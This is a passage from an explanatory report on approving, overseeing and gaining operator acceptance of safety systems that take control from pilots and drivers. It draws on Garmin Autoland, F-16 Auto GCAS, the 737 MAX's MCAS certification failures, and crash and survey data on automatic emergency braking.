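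The pilots would have needed to know Autoland's limits to monitor it properly. It doesn't avoid other aircraft or abandon a landing if the runway is blocked. A pilot who is watching can cancel it and climb away by hand, but only if they know that it won't do so by itself. The King Air's flight manual supplement doesn't mention this limitation, according to The Air Current, and it restricts Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation.

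Garmin could let a conscious pilot change the radio frequency or correct the radio message without cancelling the landing. Letting the pilot choose a different airport would be a bigger change. Each option adds a setting that the crew could misunderstand or a frightened passenger could press. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant quoted by The Air Current, argues that automating a whole function is generally safer because it removes errors in the interaction between people and machines. That is a good reason to keep flight control all-or-nothing, but a much weaker reason to deny the pilot control of the radio, because a wrong radio setting is unlikely to crash the aircraft.

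*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the King Air's was still the only recorded use of Autoland in a real emergency, though more than 2,500 aircraft had the system. A system that worked only half the time would have had an even chance of succeeding in that one emergency, so the evidence for Autoland's reliability still comes mostly from Garmin's test flights.

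## Approving a control-taking system and monitoring it in service

Regulators usually have to approve a control-taking system before it has faced many real emergencies, as they did with Autoland, and they must also allow for accidents the system itself may cause. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) proposes a way to weigh both considerations. The FAA sponsored the study, but it isn't FAA policy. It covers Auto GCAS for single-engine propeller aircraft weighing up to 6,000 pounds.

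### The risk ratio

The proposal borrows a measure from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners:

risk ratio = risk of collision with the system / risk of collision without it

A ratio of zero means the system prevents every collision. A ratio of one means it makes no overall difference, and a ratio above one means it makes flying more dangerous. The numerator must include collisions the system isn't designed to prevent, collisions it tries and fails to prevent, and collisions it causes.

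Suppose a fleet of small aircraft flies 100 million hours and would hit the ground 100 times without the system. The system is not designed to prevent 20 of those collisions, perhaps because it switches itself off near runways, and it fails to prevent four of the other 80. If it never caused a collision, 24 would remain, and the ratio would be 24/100, or 0.24.

LeClair and colleagues would allow one intervention that creates a collision risk per 100,000 hours of cruising flight, and one per 10,000 hours near airports. Even at the stricter cruising limit, this fleet would have 1,000 such interventions. The ratio depends on how often the pilot fails to recover from them.

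| Dangerous interventions that end in a crash | Crashes the system causes | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.34 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 100 | 1.24 |

Pilots have to recover from more than 92% of these interventions for the system to do any good overall. The figure of 100 collisions is invented, but the proposed limit is clearly generous. The FAA's baseline for US general aviation is 0.98 fatal accidents from all causes per 100,000 hours, so the limit allows about as many dangerous interventions as there are fatal accidents now.

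A system can have a ratio below one and still shift risk unfairly. At 0.74 there are 74 crashes instead of 100, but 50 of those 74 happen to people who were in no danger until the system acted. LeClair and colleagues accept that a system can't be perfect, but they set a stricter limit on creating danger than on failing to prevent it. Citing the 737 MAX, they argue that a manufacturer can't win approval just by showing that its system prevents collisions.

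### From a type of failure to a software standard

The proposal divides unneeded interventions into two classes, nuisance and erroneous, and gives each a severity. It does the same for failed recoveries.

| Event | Meaning | Severity | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | The system works as designed but acts too early | Minor | 1 in 1,000 hours when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains, and 1 in 10 hours in continuous low flight there |
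| Erroneous activation | The system acts for no obvious reason, or much too early because of a fault such as a map error | Major, or hazardous if it could cause a collision | If hazardous, 1 in 100,000 hours when cruising and 1 in 10,000 near airports |
| Failed recovery | The system responds to real danger but the aircraft still hits the ground | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000 hours |

The same erroneous activation can be major on a clear day and hazardous in cloud. A pilot who can see the ground will quickly recognise an unnecessary climbing turn, but in cloud has to check other instruments first.

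The worst failure that the system itself could introduce determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the software. For a hazardous failure in this class of aircraft, the software must meet design assurance level C, on a scale from A (strictest) to E. At level C, tests must run every statement in the code at least once. Level B, which airliners normally need for hazardous failures, also requires tests of both outcomes of every decision in the code. These levels describe how carefully the manufacturer built and tested the software, not how often it fails.

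The severity rating also depends on how much control authority the system has. LeClair and colleagues assume that it sends its commands through a separate autopilot, which limits how sharply the aircraft can manoeuvre. A fault could then send the aircraft in the wrong direction but couldn't move the controls to their full extent. If the system weren't separate from the autopilot, they would treat it as an autopilot and require further safeguards.

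The limit for failed recoveries looks lax for a catastrophic outcome. LeClair and colleagues reason that the aircraft is already close to crashing, so the system only has to succeed more often than the pilot would. This is the condition *e* > *h* from the earlier threshold for taking control, and it makes sense for each activation. But the TCAS limit they adopt is a rate per flight hour. If real danger arises once in a million hours, a system that failed every time would easily meet that limit. A regulator should instead limit the share of needed interventions that fail.

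Flight tests can't establish rates this low. LeClair and colleagues flew an experimental system for 61.3 hours. Even with no nuisance activations in that time, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about one in 20 hours. They would need about 3,000 hours without a nuisance activation to support a claim of one in 1,000 hours, and 300,000 to support one in 100,000. They therefore call for simulating very large numbers of randomly varied flights. Simulation can supply enough hours, but it tests only the faults that somebody thought to include, and Airbus hadn't thought of the data spikes that caused Qantas Flight 72 to pitch down.

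### How MCAS got through certification

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns. It could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high. In early 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original limit, and dropped the load-factor condition, which had been an independent check on whether MCAS should act.

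The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not.

After the second crash, the FAA asked experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA to review the certification. Their findings are in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the FAA was too little involved with MCAS, and knew too little about it, to judge the certification work Boeing proposed. Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international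 experts* notes that the panel did not require consensus, so some conclusions may come from a minority of its members.

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as "major", which was mild enough to allow reliance on a single sensor. It assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, during which MCAS would move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees. In ten seconds, MCAS can move it the full 2.5 degrees. The House committee's report describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing never told the FAA about that session.

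The NTSB reported in 2019 that the simulator tests behind the rating also left out the other effects of a failed sensor. Test pilots dealt with a moving stabilizer, while the crews of the two lost aircraft also had a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings. The result in the risk ratio example depends on how many pilots recover from a wrong intervention, and Boeing based its estimate of that number on tests in much easier conditions than those crews faced.

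Boeing employees did much of the checking. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to confirm on its behalf that a design meets the rules. The international panel found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of these employees, and that the FAA had assigned too few specialists of its own, according to Insurance Journal (2019). In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House committee published, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced such pressure.

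Regulators have to delegate some of the checking, because none could employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner. But the regulator has to choose which parts to check itself, and the FAA couldn't make that choice well for a system it didn't understand.

Pilots were also poorly informed about MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX asked the FAA to leave the system out of the flight crew manual. FAA staff agreed, believing that it activated only in conditions airline pilots would almost never meet. Boeing wanted crews to move from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

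Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a crew command, and how that system can fail. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. The law also introduced penalties for managers who interfere with staff doing delegated approval work.

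These rules address the failures in the MCAS case, but they can't guarantee that an engineer will speak up. An expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities to retaliate against delegated staff.

### What crash records show about automatic braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has a far larger service record than any ground collision system. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that 20 carmakers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit AEB to nearly all new vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds.

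The best evidence on its effects is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. PARTS combined equipment data on 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

The analysts didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they compared crashes in which the car ran into the vehicle ahead, which automatic emergency braking (AEB) should prevent, with crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, which they assumed AEB doesn't affect. If cars without AEB hit 100 vehicles for every 100 that hit them, and cars with AEB hit only 51 for every 100, AEB has prevented about 49% of the crashes into vehicles ahead. The analysts also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

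| Type of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| The same, with a moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| The same, with a serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |

The last row is for cars that can also brake for pedestrians. AEB reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 45.5% in 2015–2017 models and by 51.6% in 2021–2023 models. It helped less in bad weather and in full-size pickup trucks. PARTS suggests that AEB may prevent fewer of the worst crashes because many involve high speed or an impaired driver.

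Every car with AEB in the study also had a collision warning. The figures therefore measure the two together and can't show how much of the benefit comes from taking control. PARTS also had no data on whether drivers had switched AEB off, so its effect when switched on could be larger than measured.

The method has a more troublesome weakness for judging a control-taking system. PARTS used crashes in which a car is hit from behind as its baseline, but these are also the most likely result of a car braking for no reason. Suppose unneeded braking made such crashes 2% more common. A measured reduction of 49.1% would then mean a true reduction of about 48.1%. If cars without AEB had equal numbers of both kinds of crash, subtracting the extra ones would leave a net benefit of about 46%. AEB would still be clearly worthwhile, but the study can't show how many extra crashes, if any, unneeded braking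 causes. PARTS defends the baseline by citing comparisons with studies that used miles travelled.

### Braking for no reason

Regulators learn about unneeded braking mainly from complaints. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 drivers reported that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. In April 2024 the agency moved the investigation to a more detailed stage and widened it to nearly 3 million vehicles. Honda suggested that some of the drivers may not have understood the system's limits.

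The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the cars brake without cause. There is one complaint for every 6,000 cars, but most drivers who experience a single odd stop will never report it, and some who do may have missed a real hazard that the car braked for. Crash recorders don't help much either, because they generally save data only after an event such as a collision, so a sudden stop on an empty road may leave no record that an investigator can use.

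Manufacturers can respond much faster when cars are connected. In October 2021, a Tesla software update caused false collision warnings and sometimes unexpected braking. Owners began reporting the problem almost immediately, and within hours Tesla had stopped the update and turned off automatic braking in affected cars until it could send a correction. It then filed a formal recall of 11,704 vehicles. The same connection lets a manufacturer introduce a fault into thousands of cars overnight, so a regulator has to monitor software changes long after it approves the original system.

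### The US braking rule

In 2024 NHTSA adopted a safety standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, that requires much more than most current systems can do. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at speeds up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimates that these requirements would prevent at least 360 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries a year.

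Carmakers challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

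Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since about 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure shows that carmakers can fit the technology, but it also weakens the case against a delay, which would only postpone the improvement from current systems to better ones.

Higher speeds make unneeded braking harder to avoid. At 50 miles per hour, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared has to start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. The 2-metre swerve in the earlier steering example takes only about 0.8 seconds, so for more than half a second the car has to brake even though an alert driver could still be planning to steer around the obstacle.

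The 2024 rule includes two tests for false activation. In one the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. These tests can reveal an obvious flaw but can't show that unneeded stops are rare. NHTSA is now asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops, which it needs to calculate anything like a risk ratio.

Under the 2024 rule, carmakers can't fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except in law enforcement vehicles. A control with another purpose, such as a towing mode, may turn it off as a side effect. The changes NHTSA listed in November 2026 don't include this restriction. Regulation 152, the United Nations rule that many other countries use for AEB, allows an off switch, but the driver must take at least two deliberate actions to use it, and AEB comes back on the next time the car starts. That seems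 a better compromise while nobody knows how common false braking is, because a driver with a faulty sensor can stop the car from braking repeatedly.

### What an oversight body needs

UN Regulation 157 shows what a duty to keep records can look like. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorways while the driver is free to stop watching the road. Each car must log the following events, among others, with the time and the software version:

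- the driver switching the system off or overriding it with the steering wheel, brake or accelerator
- the system reducing or suppressing the driver's input
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a request for the driver to take over, and the reason for it
- a detected collision or a severe failure

The log must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation treats as about six months of use, and it must survive a serious crash. Manufacturers must also monitor safety incidents and report critical ones to the authority that approved the vehicle.

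A similar log for AEB would have helped in the Honda investigation by showing when each car braked and whether the driver pressed the accelerator in response. To show whether anything was in the road, the car would also have to save a few seconds of sensor data around each intervention, including those that don't end in a crash. An independent reviewer could then classify a random sample as needed or unneeded. Random sampling matters because complaints come mostly from people the system annoyed rather than people it saved.

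The regulator should also decide in advance how many dangerous interventions will trigger action. Suppose a new system is allowed one per 100,000 hours, and the fleet flies 200,000 hours in its first year. A system that just meets the limit will produce two on average, with less than a 2% chance of six or more, so six would be strong grounds for suspending it. But if the true rate is three times the limit, the fleet has only a 55% chance of reaching six in that year. A lower trigger of four, for an investigation, would catch such a system about 85% of the time, but it would also have a 14% chance of prompting an investigation of a system that just meets the limit.

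Waiting for incidents to accumulate before acting is much harder to defend when one event can kill everyone on board. A month after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if it was not corrected. The agency left the aircraft in service, relying on its revised emergency procedure until Boeing could change the software. It grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, saying that satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two accidents. The FAA should have stopped flights after the first crash until it had tested the procedure with ordinary crews, because the procedure depended on pilots doing under pressure what one crew had just failed to do.

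Withdrawing a system also carries risk. Turning off AEB in every car because of a few unneeded stops would roughly double the number of crashes into the vehicle ahead. A sensible test for permanent withdrawal is whether the risk ratio shows that people would be safer without the system. If only one model or software version is faulty, the regulator can suspend that one and leave the rest working.

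Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on the records. For MCAS, knowledge of the sensor, the stabilizer's movement, the pilots' reactions and the training was spread among different groups at Boeing and the FAA. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have a named company responsible for how it drives. A control-taking system likewise needs a named company with access to the intervention records, the power to switch the system off across the fleet, and a duty to tell the regulator whenever a design change invalidates the original safety assessment.

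## Gaining the acceptance of operators and users

Even with a regulator's approval, a system that can take control from its operators protects nobody if they leave it switched off. F-16 pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, so its success depended on their choosing to fly with software that could take control of the aircraft. Earlier systems that only warned pilots of a collision with the ground gave so many false alarms that pilots switched them off, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014), a study of the engineers who worked on Auto GCAS.

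A better warning wouldn't have solved the problem, because an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to respond consistently with a proper recovery, and pilots consider a warning a nuisance if it comes more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible recovery. An automatic recovery doesn't need to allow for reaction time, so it can start later. In this respect, pilots may find a system that takes control easier to accept than one that warns them.

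### Fifteen test pilots

Before the Air Force put Auto GCAS into service, researchers studied 15 experimental test pilots who had flown it. Lyons and colleagues describe this group, as do Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The pilots were 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65, who had worked with the system for a median of 2.5 years. They filled in an online questionnaire, and interviewers then spent 20 to 60 minutes asking each of them what had made them trust or distrust the system. The researchers also watched test missions and joined pilots at conferences and meals.

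The pilots trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided unneeded interventions. They said it didn't pull up any sooner than they would have. They also knew the manoeuvre, since their training had taught them to roll the wings level and pull 5 g near the ground.

They had also seen it work. According to Air Combat Command, tests that ended in autumn 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights, with no failures. If real emergencies resemble the tests, this record gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one recovery in 560 would fail, which a disoriented pilot is unlikely to match.

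Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to mark on a graph how capable they thought the system was and how much they trusted it, both when they first encountered it and at the time of the study. The eleven who did so tended to start with less trust than their rating of the system's capability justified, and their trust later rose to just below that level. The pilots attributed this caution partly to their training. Because they rated both capability and trust themselves, the graph shows only that their trust moved closer to their opinion of the system, which could have been wrong.

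Most of the pilots (64%) were comfortable with level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts and then tells the human. Pilots with the least experience of Auto GCAS gave the lowest ratings. Experience may have made pilots more accepting of the system, or those who liked it may have chosen to work on it for longer.

Trust also suffered for reasons that had little to do with the software. One rumour was that Auto GCAS didn't work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed had it installed. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had used a different system, perhaps one with a similar name.

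Pride was another obstacle. Nearly every pilot mentioned a colleague who had died by flying a working aircraft into the ground, but several described Auto GCAS as good for other pilots and didn't mention their own safety. Some people in the Air Force believed that such crashes weed out weak pilots. Pilots who think their own risk is near zero see almost no benefit to outweigh an unneeded intervention, which may be why these pilots cared so much about false alarms.

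Supporters promoted Auto GCAS as improving combat ability as well as safety. Test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did. They also said their respect for the engineers had given them some trust in the system before they flew it.

These pilots had helped test the product they were judging, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have biased the results in its favour. Niedober and colleagues add that pilots who don't know the system may still resist it.

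### Flying closer to the ground

Promoting a safety system as a combat advantage could encourage pilots to use it as one. The designers of Auto GCAS intended pilots to fly exactly as they had before. But three of the 15 test pilots said having the system would change how pilots fly, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower because of it.

Much of this worry concerned a pair of chevrons on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. The chevrons appear at the sides when the system detects a possible collision, move towards each other as the danger grows, and meet when the automatic recovery begins. Pilots said the chevrons helped them anticipate a recovery, and some pointed out that a pilot who sees them closing can pull up before it starts. But a daring pilot could also use them to judge how much further to go before the recovery begins.

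Test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should appear by default. Pilots who test systems during development typically wanted them off, while those who test whether a system suits operational use typically wanted them on.

A rough calculation shows how much riskier flying would have to become to cancel the benefit. If the system prevents a share *e* of ground collisions, and pilots get into *k* times as many dangerous situations as before, then

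collisions with the system / collisions without it = *k*(1 − *e*)

The benefit disappears when *k* reaches 1/(1 − *e*). With *e* at 98%, the designers' target, pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often to cancel the benefit. If the system were unavailable for a tenth of the time and pilots went on flying just as boldly, *e* would fall to about 88% and the break-even point to about 8.5 times. Both figures leave a wide margin, so a modest increase in boldness isn't a good reason to withhold the system.

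The weak point of this calculation is that *e* may change. The 98% figure comes from past accidents, in which nobody was using the chevrons to judge how low they could go. Koltai and colleagues proposed giving the chevrons to some pilots in a simulator but not to others, and comparing how low the two groups flew. That would be much more informative than asking pilots what they expect to do.

### Pilots in operational squadrons

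Ordinary F-16 pilots also came to trust Auto GCAS. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed pilots during the first year of a field study and found that they generally welcomed the system and trusted it appropriately. They remained somewhat sceptical, took account of the lives it had saved, and tended to blame its faults on hardware. Blaming the hardware protects trust in the software, but it could also lead pilots to overlook a software fault.

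Two findings surprised the researchers. Pilots reported that activations did not damage a pilot's reputation, which is encouraging because some in the profession thought only weak pilots needed such help. The researchers also found that the anticipation display could change how pilots flew on operations, much as the test pilots had feared.

Shortly after the Air Force introduced Auto GCAS, Richardson, Truong and colleagues surveyed 142 active-duty F-16 pilots to measure what led them to use it (*Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, 2017). The technology acceptance model is a standard theory that people use a technology if they find it useful, and are more likely to find it useful if it is easy to use. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) reports that perceived usefulness was strongly related to use. Ease of use was only moderately related to usefulness,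 which makes sense for a system that needs almost no operating.

The survey is less useful for deciding what to change. Pilots reported their opinions and their use at about the same time, so it is unclear whether they kept the system on because they found it useful or came to find it useful after keeping it on. A designer would need to know which pilots switched it off and what happened on the flights just before they did.

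Early saves probably helped pilots accept the system. Within four months of entering service in 2014, it had saved two pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In the first save, it pulled an aircraft out of a steep attack on a ground target a split second before impact. Air Force Reserve Command reported that one pilot who later saw a recovery firsthand said, "It does what it's supposed to and it works."

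The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the number saved as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® AI and Autonomy* gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and the head of the company's Israeli division repeated that figure at a conference, NEWSru.co.il reported in December 2026. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system and sells it, so the laboratory's figure is the better one to quote, though it may be lower only because it is older.

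By either count, the system saves about one pilot a year. More than 600 F-16s had it by 2016, so most pilots will never need it, and their trust has to come from briefings and other people's stories.

Air forces want the system as well. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's air force wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster work on installing Auto GCAS, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times). Both sides began testing new flight software in July, and Taiwan expects to finish the upgrade by the end of 2028. This shows that commanders value the system, but not that the pilots who are in the cockpit when it takes over accept it.

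### Automatic missile evasion

Engineers are now trying to make fighters avoid enemy missiles automatically, as some already avoid the ground. In a project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin and students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School developed AI software that manoeuvres a fighter to escape a missile. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the project's purpose to that of Auto GCAS.

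The software learned from billions of simulated missions and then directly controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16 used as a flying laboratory. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points in flight. Engineers could correct the software and send a new version to the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) says it is unclear whether the project went through the cycle of flying and retraining repeatedly or only once.

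These tests show whether the software can fly the manoeuvre, but not whether pilots would accept it. The conditions that made Auto GCAS acceptable may be hard to reproduce. Almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, but a pilot under missile attack may have good reasons to hold course for a few more seconds, for example to finish an attack or protect another aircraft. The missile may also miss, so there is no obvious last moment when every pilot would agree that the machine should act.

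The escape would also be less familiar to pilots, because Auto GCAS always flies the same manoeuvre, whereas evading a missile can involve hard turns, flares and electronic jamming in many combinations. Updating the software within hours is useful for engineers, but pilots can't learn to trust a manoeuvre that changes every week. A sensible first trial would have the software fly the escape only when the pilot asks for it, and record when it would have acted on its own. Pilots could then mark which of those interventions they would have resented.

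### A simulated car that overruled its driver

Members of the public lack a fighter pilot's training, and few have had a machine take control from them in an emergency. In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues gave 24 people that experience in a driving simulator at Bosch, the German car parts maker. The participants came from Bosch and a nearby university. All but one claimed a high or very high affinity for technology, so they were probably more welcoming of such a system than most drivers.

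Each participant drove two routes. On one, a police car sped across a junction just as the participant pulled out, and the simulated car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On the other, the experimenters had the participant take a photograph and write a message while driving, so that the participant missed a road sign. The car then braked hard and made the turn itself. As soon as the car started braking, half the participants heard beeps and the other half heard a spoken explanation.

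| What participants said | Number out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Wanted the safety function in their own car | 23 |
| Wanted a warning before the car took over | 23 |
| Would hand over control in critical situations, in answer to a more abstract question | 8 |
| Would stop using such a system after it behaved erratically | 14 |
| Would use it again after it behaved erratically | 2 |

Maurer and colleagues treat the apparent contradiction between 23 and 8 as a sign that people's views are unsettled. The gap is too large to be explained by the small sample, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 79% to nearly 100% for the first answer and from 16% to 55% for the second. But the two questions were quite different. Participants answered the first just after the car had rescued them, while the second figure comes from open-ended answers to a question about what makes a system trustworthy and whether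 trusting technology differs from trusting a person. Ten of the 24 said that it would depend on the situation, which is reasonable and compatible with wanting the car to brake for a police car.

The last two rows are more worrying for a manufacturer, because the simulated car never made a mistake and real cars do. Suppose that half of a system's interventions are unneeded and that 14 in 24 drivers would give up after the first unneeded one. By the third intervention, seven in eight drivers would have met at least one mistake, and about half of all drivers would have stopped using the system. People are often more forgiving than they say they will be, but the calculation shows why good impressions from a flawless demonstration may not last.

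Participants were much less enthusiastic about the car making a turn for them. Some liked it because they often got lost, but one said it felt like an emergency and another worried about losing their driving skills. This fits Inagaki and Sheridan's suggestion that people resist a machine that stops them from doing what they want. However, participants were also busy with a phone when the car turned, so surprise may explain part of their reaction.

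In the videos, people tried to counter the car's turn with the steering wheel and pedals. They showed little visible reaction when it avoided the police car, and most kept pressing the accelerator. Software should treat a pressed accelerator as an override only if the driver's input changes, such as with a sudden harder push. Many designers would count a firm press as an override, but in this experiment that rule could have cancelled the braking for people who later said they wanted it.

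A spoken explanation made people like the system more, and some took their foot off the accelerator when they heard it. But people who heard it also waited longer to drive on after the car returned control to them, and one asked whether they were allowed to drive again. The car should therefore also tell drivers when they have control again.

An explanation from the car can't persuade everyone. One participant who thought he had the situation under control told the car that it was lying. Fighter pilots can review a flight afterwards, but a driver who never saw the hazard has only the car's explanation to go on. A short recording of the police car, shown after the participant's own car had stopped, might have been more convincing.

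Nearly everyone wanted a warning first, but that may not be possible when a car appears a second before impact. An earlier warning would also sound in many situations that drivers could handle themselves. Fighter pilots stopped trusting ground warnings for the same reason.

### Letting people adjust the machine

People may accept an imperfect machine more readily if they have some influence over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how students had ranked on a standardised test. Participants could earn more money for accurate predictions, and they had to choose between their own judgement and a statistical model. The researchers told them that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average.

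In one of the experiments, about half of the participants chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by a limited amount, about 70% chose it. The share was almost the same whether the limit was ten points, five or two. Two points is about a ninth of the model's average error, so even control that could hardly affect the result made people more willing to use the model.

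This suggests that a system that takes control from its operator should offer a small range of settings, all of them safe. For example, drivers could choose whether automatic braking starts slightly earlier or later, as many cars already let them do for collision warnings. This would reduce protection only slightly and might keep many more drivers from switching the system off.

Unlike drivers in an emergency, though, the experiment's participants weren't in danger, and they calmly adjusted one prediction at a time. A driver would choose a setting months before an emergency and may have forgotten it by then. Adjustment also isn't always necessary, because pilots accepted Auto GCAS even though they couldn't change the timing or strength of its recovery. But they could switch it off, and the timing already matched what test pilots had chosen for themselves.

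### The sense of agency

Automation can also change people's sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions produce what happens. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), participants supervised a simulated aircraft with different amounts of automation and rated their own control lower as the automation did more.

The researchers also used an indirect measure. When people cause something deliberately, they tend to underestimate the delay between their action and its result. This effect, called intentional binding, also weakened as automation increased. This measure has the advantage that participants can't easily guess what answer the experimenter wants.

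Researchers dispute what intentional binding measures, however. Suzuki and colleagues, in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), found that the delay seemed just as short when people only watched a virtual hand press a button. The effect may therefore reflect a belief that one event caused another, regardless of who acted. The ratings in Berberian's experiment don't have this problem, so the overall conclusion is still plausible.

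The trade-off is more concrete with assistive robots, because their users depend on them for everyday tasks. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) studied people operating a robot arm that combined their commands with its own. More autonomy improved performance but reduced their sense of agency. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), a study of people with spinal cord injuries, found that using a robot arm in automatic mode took much less effort, but people who controlled it manually were more satisfied.

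Some users would reasonably object to the automatic mode, even though a designer who measured only speed and success would choose it in both cases. Someone who needs help with eating may care more about deciding what happens next than about finishing sooner. A slower meal mostly affects the user, so the user should choose. That argument is weaker for a car, because a driver who prefers to keep control can injure someone else.

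These experiments also involved help that lasted for the whole task. Auto GCAS takes control for a few seconds, and most pilots will never need it to, so it has little effect on the sense of agency during an ordinary flight. Lane-keeping assistance, which acts every few minutes, is much more like the robot arm. The racing experiment at Silverstone found that drivers felt more in control with frequent small corrections than with rarer, larger ones, so designers of systems that act often should consider the size and frequency of corrections as well as the total amount.

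### What drivers leave switched on

Whether people leave a system switched on is better evidence of acceptance than what they say after an hour in a simulator. In 2017, IIHS researchers reported on nearly 1,000 cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention, which includes collision warnings and automatic braking, was on in 93% of the cars that had it. Systems that warn drivers about leaving their lane or steer them back into it were on in only 51%.

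This fits what the fighter pilots said. Crash prevention seldom acts, and when it does the driver can often see why. Lane systems react every time a driver drifts over a line or changes lanes without signalling, and most of those drivers are in no danger. The 93% probably overstates how many drivers actively want automatic braking, since some will never have looked for the switch. But some drivers won't have looked for the lane system's switch either, and about half of those systems were off.

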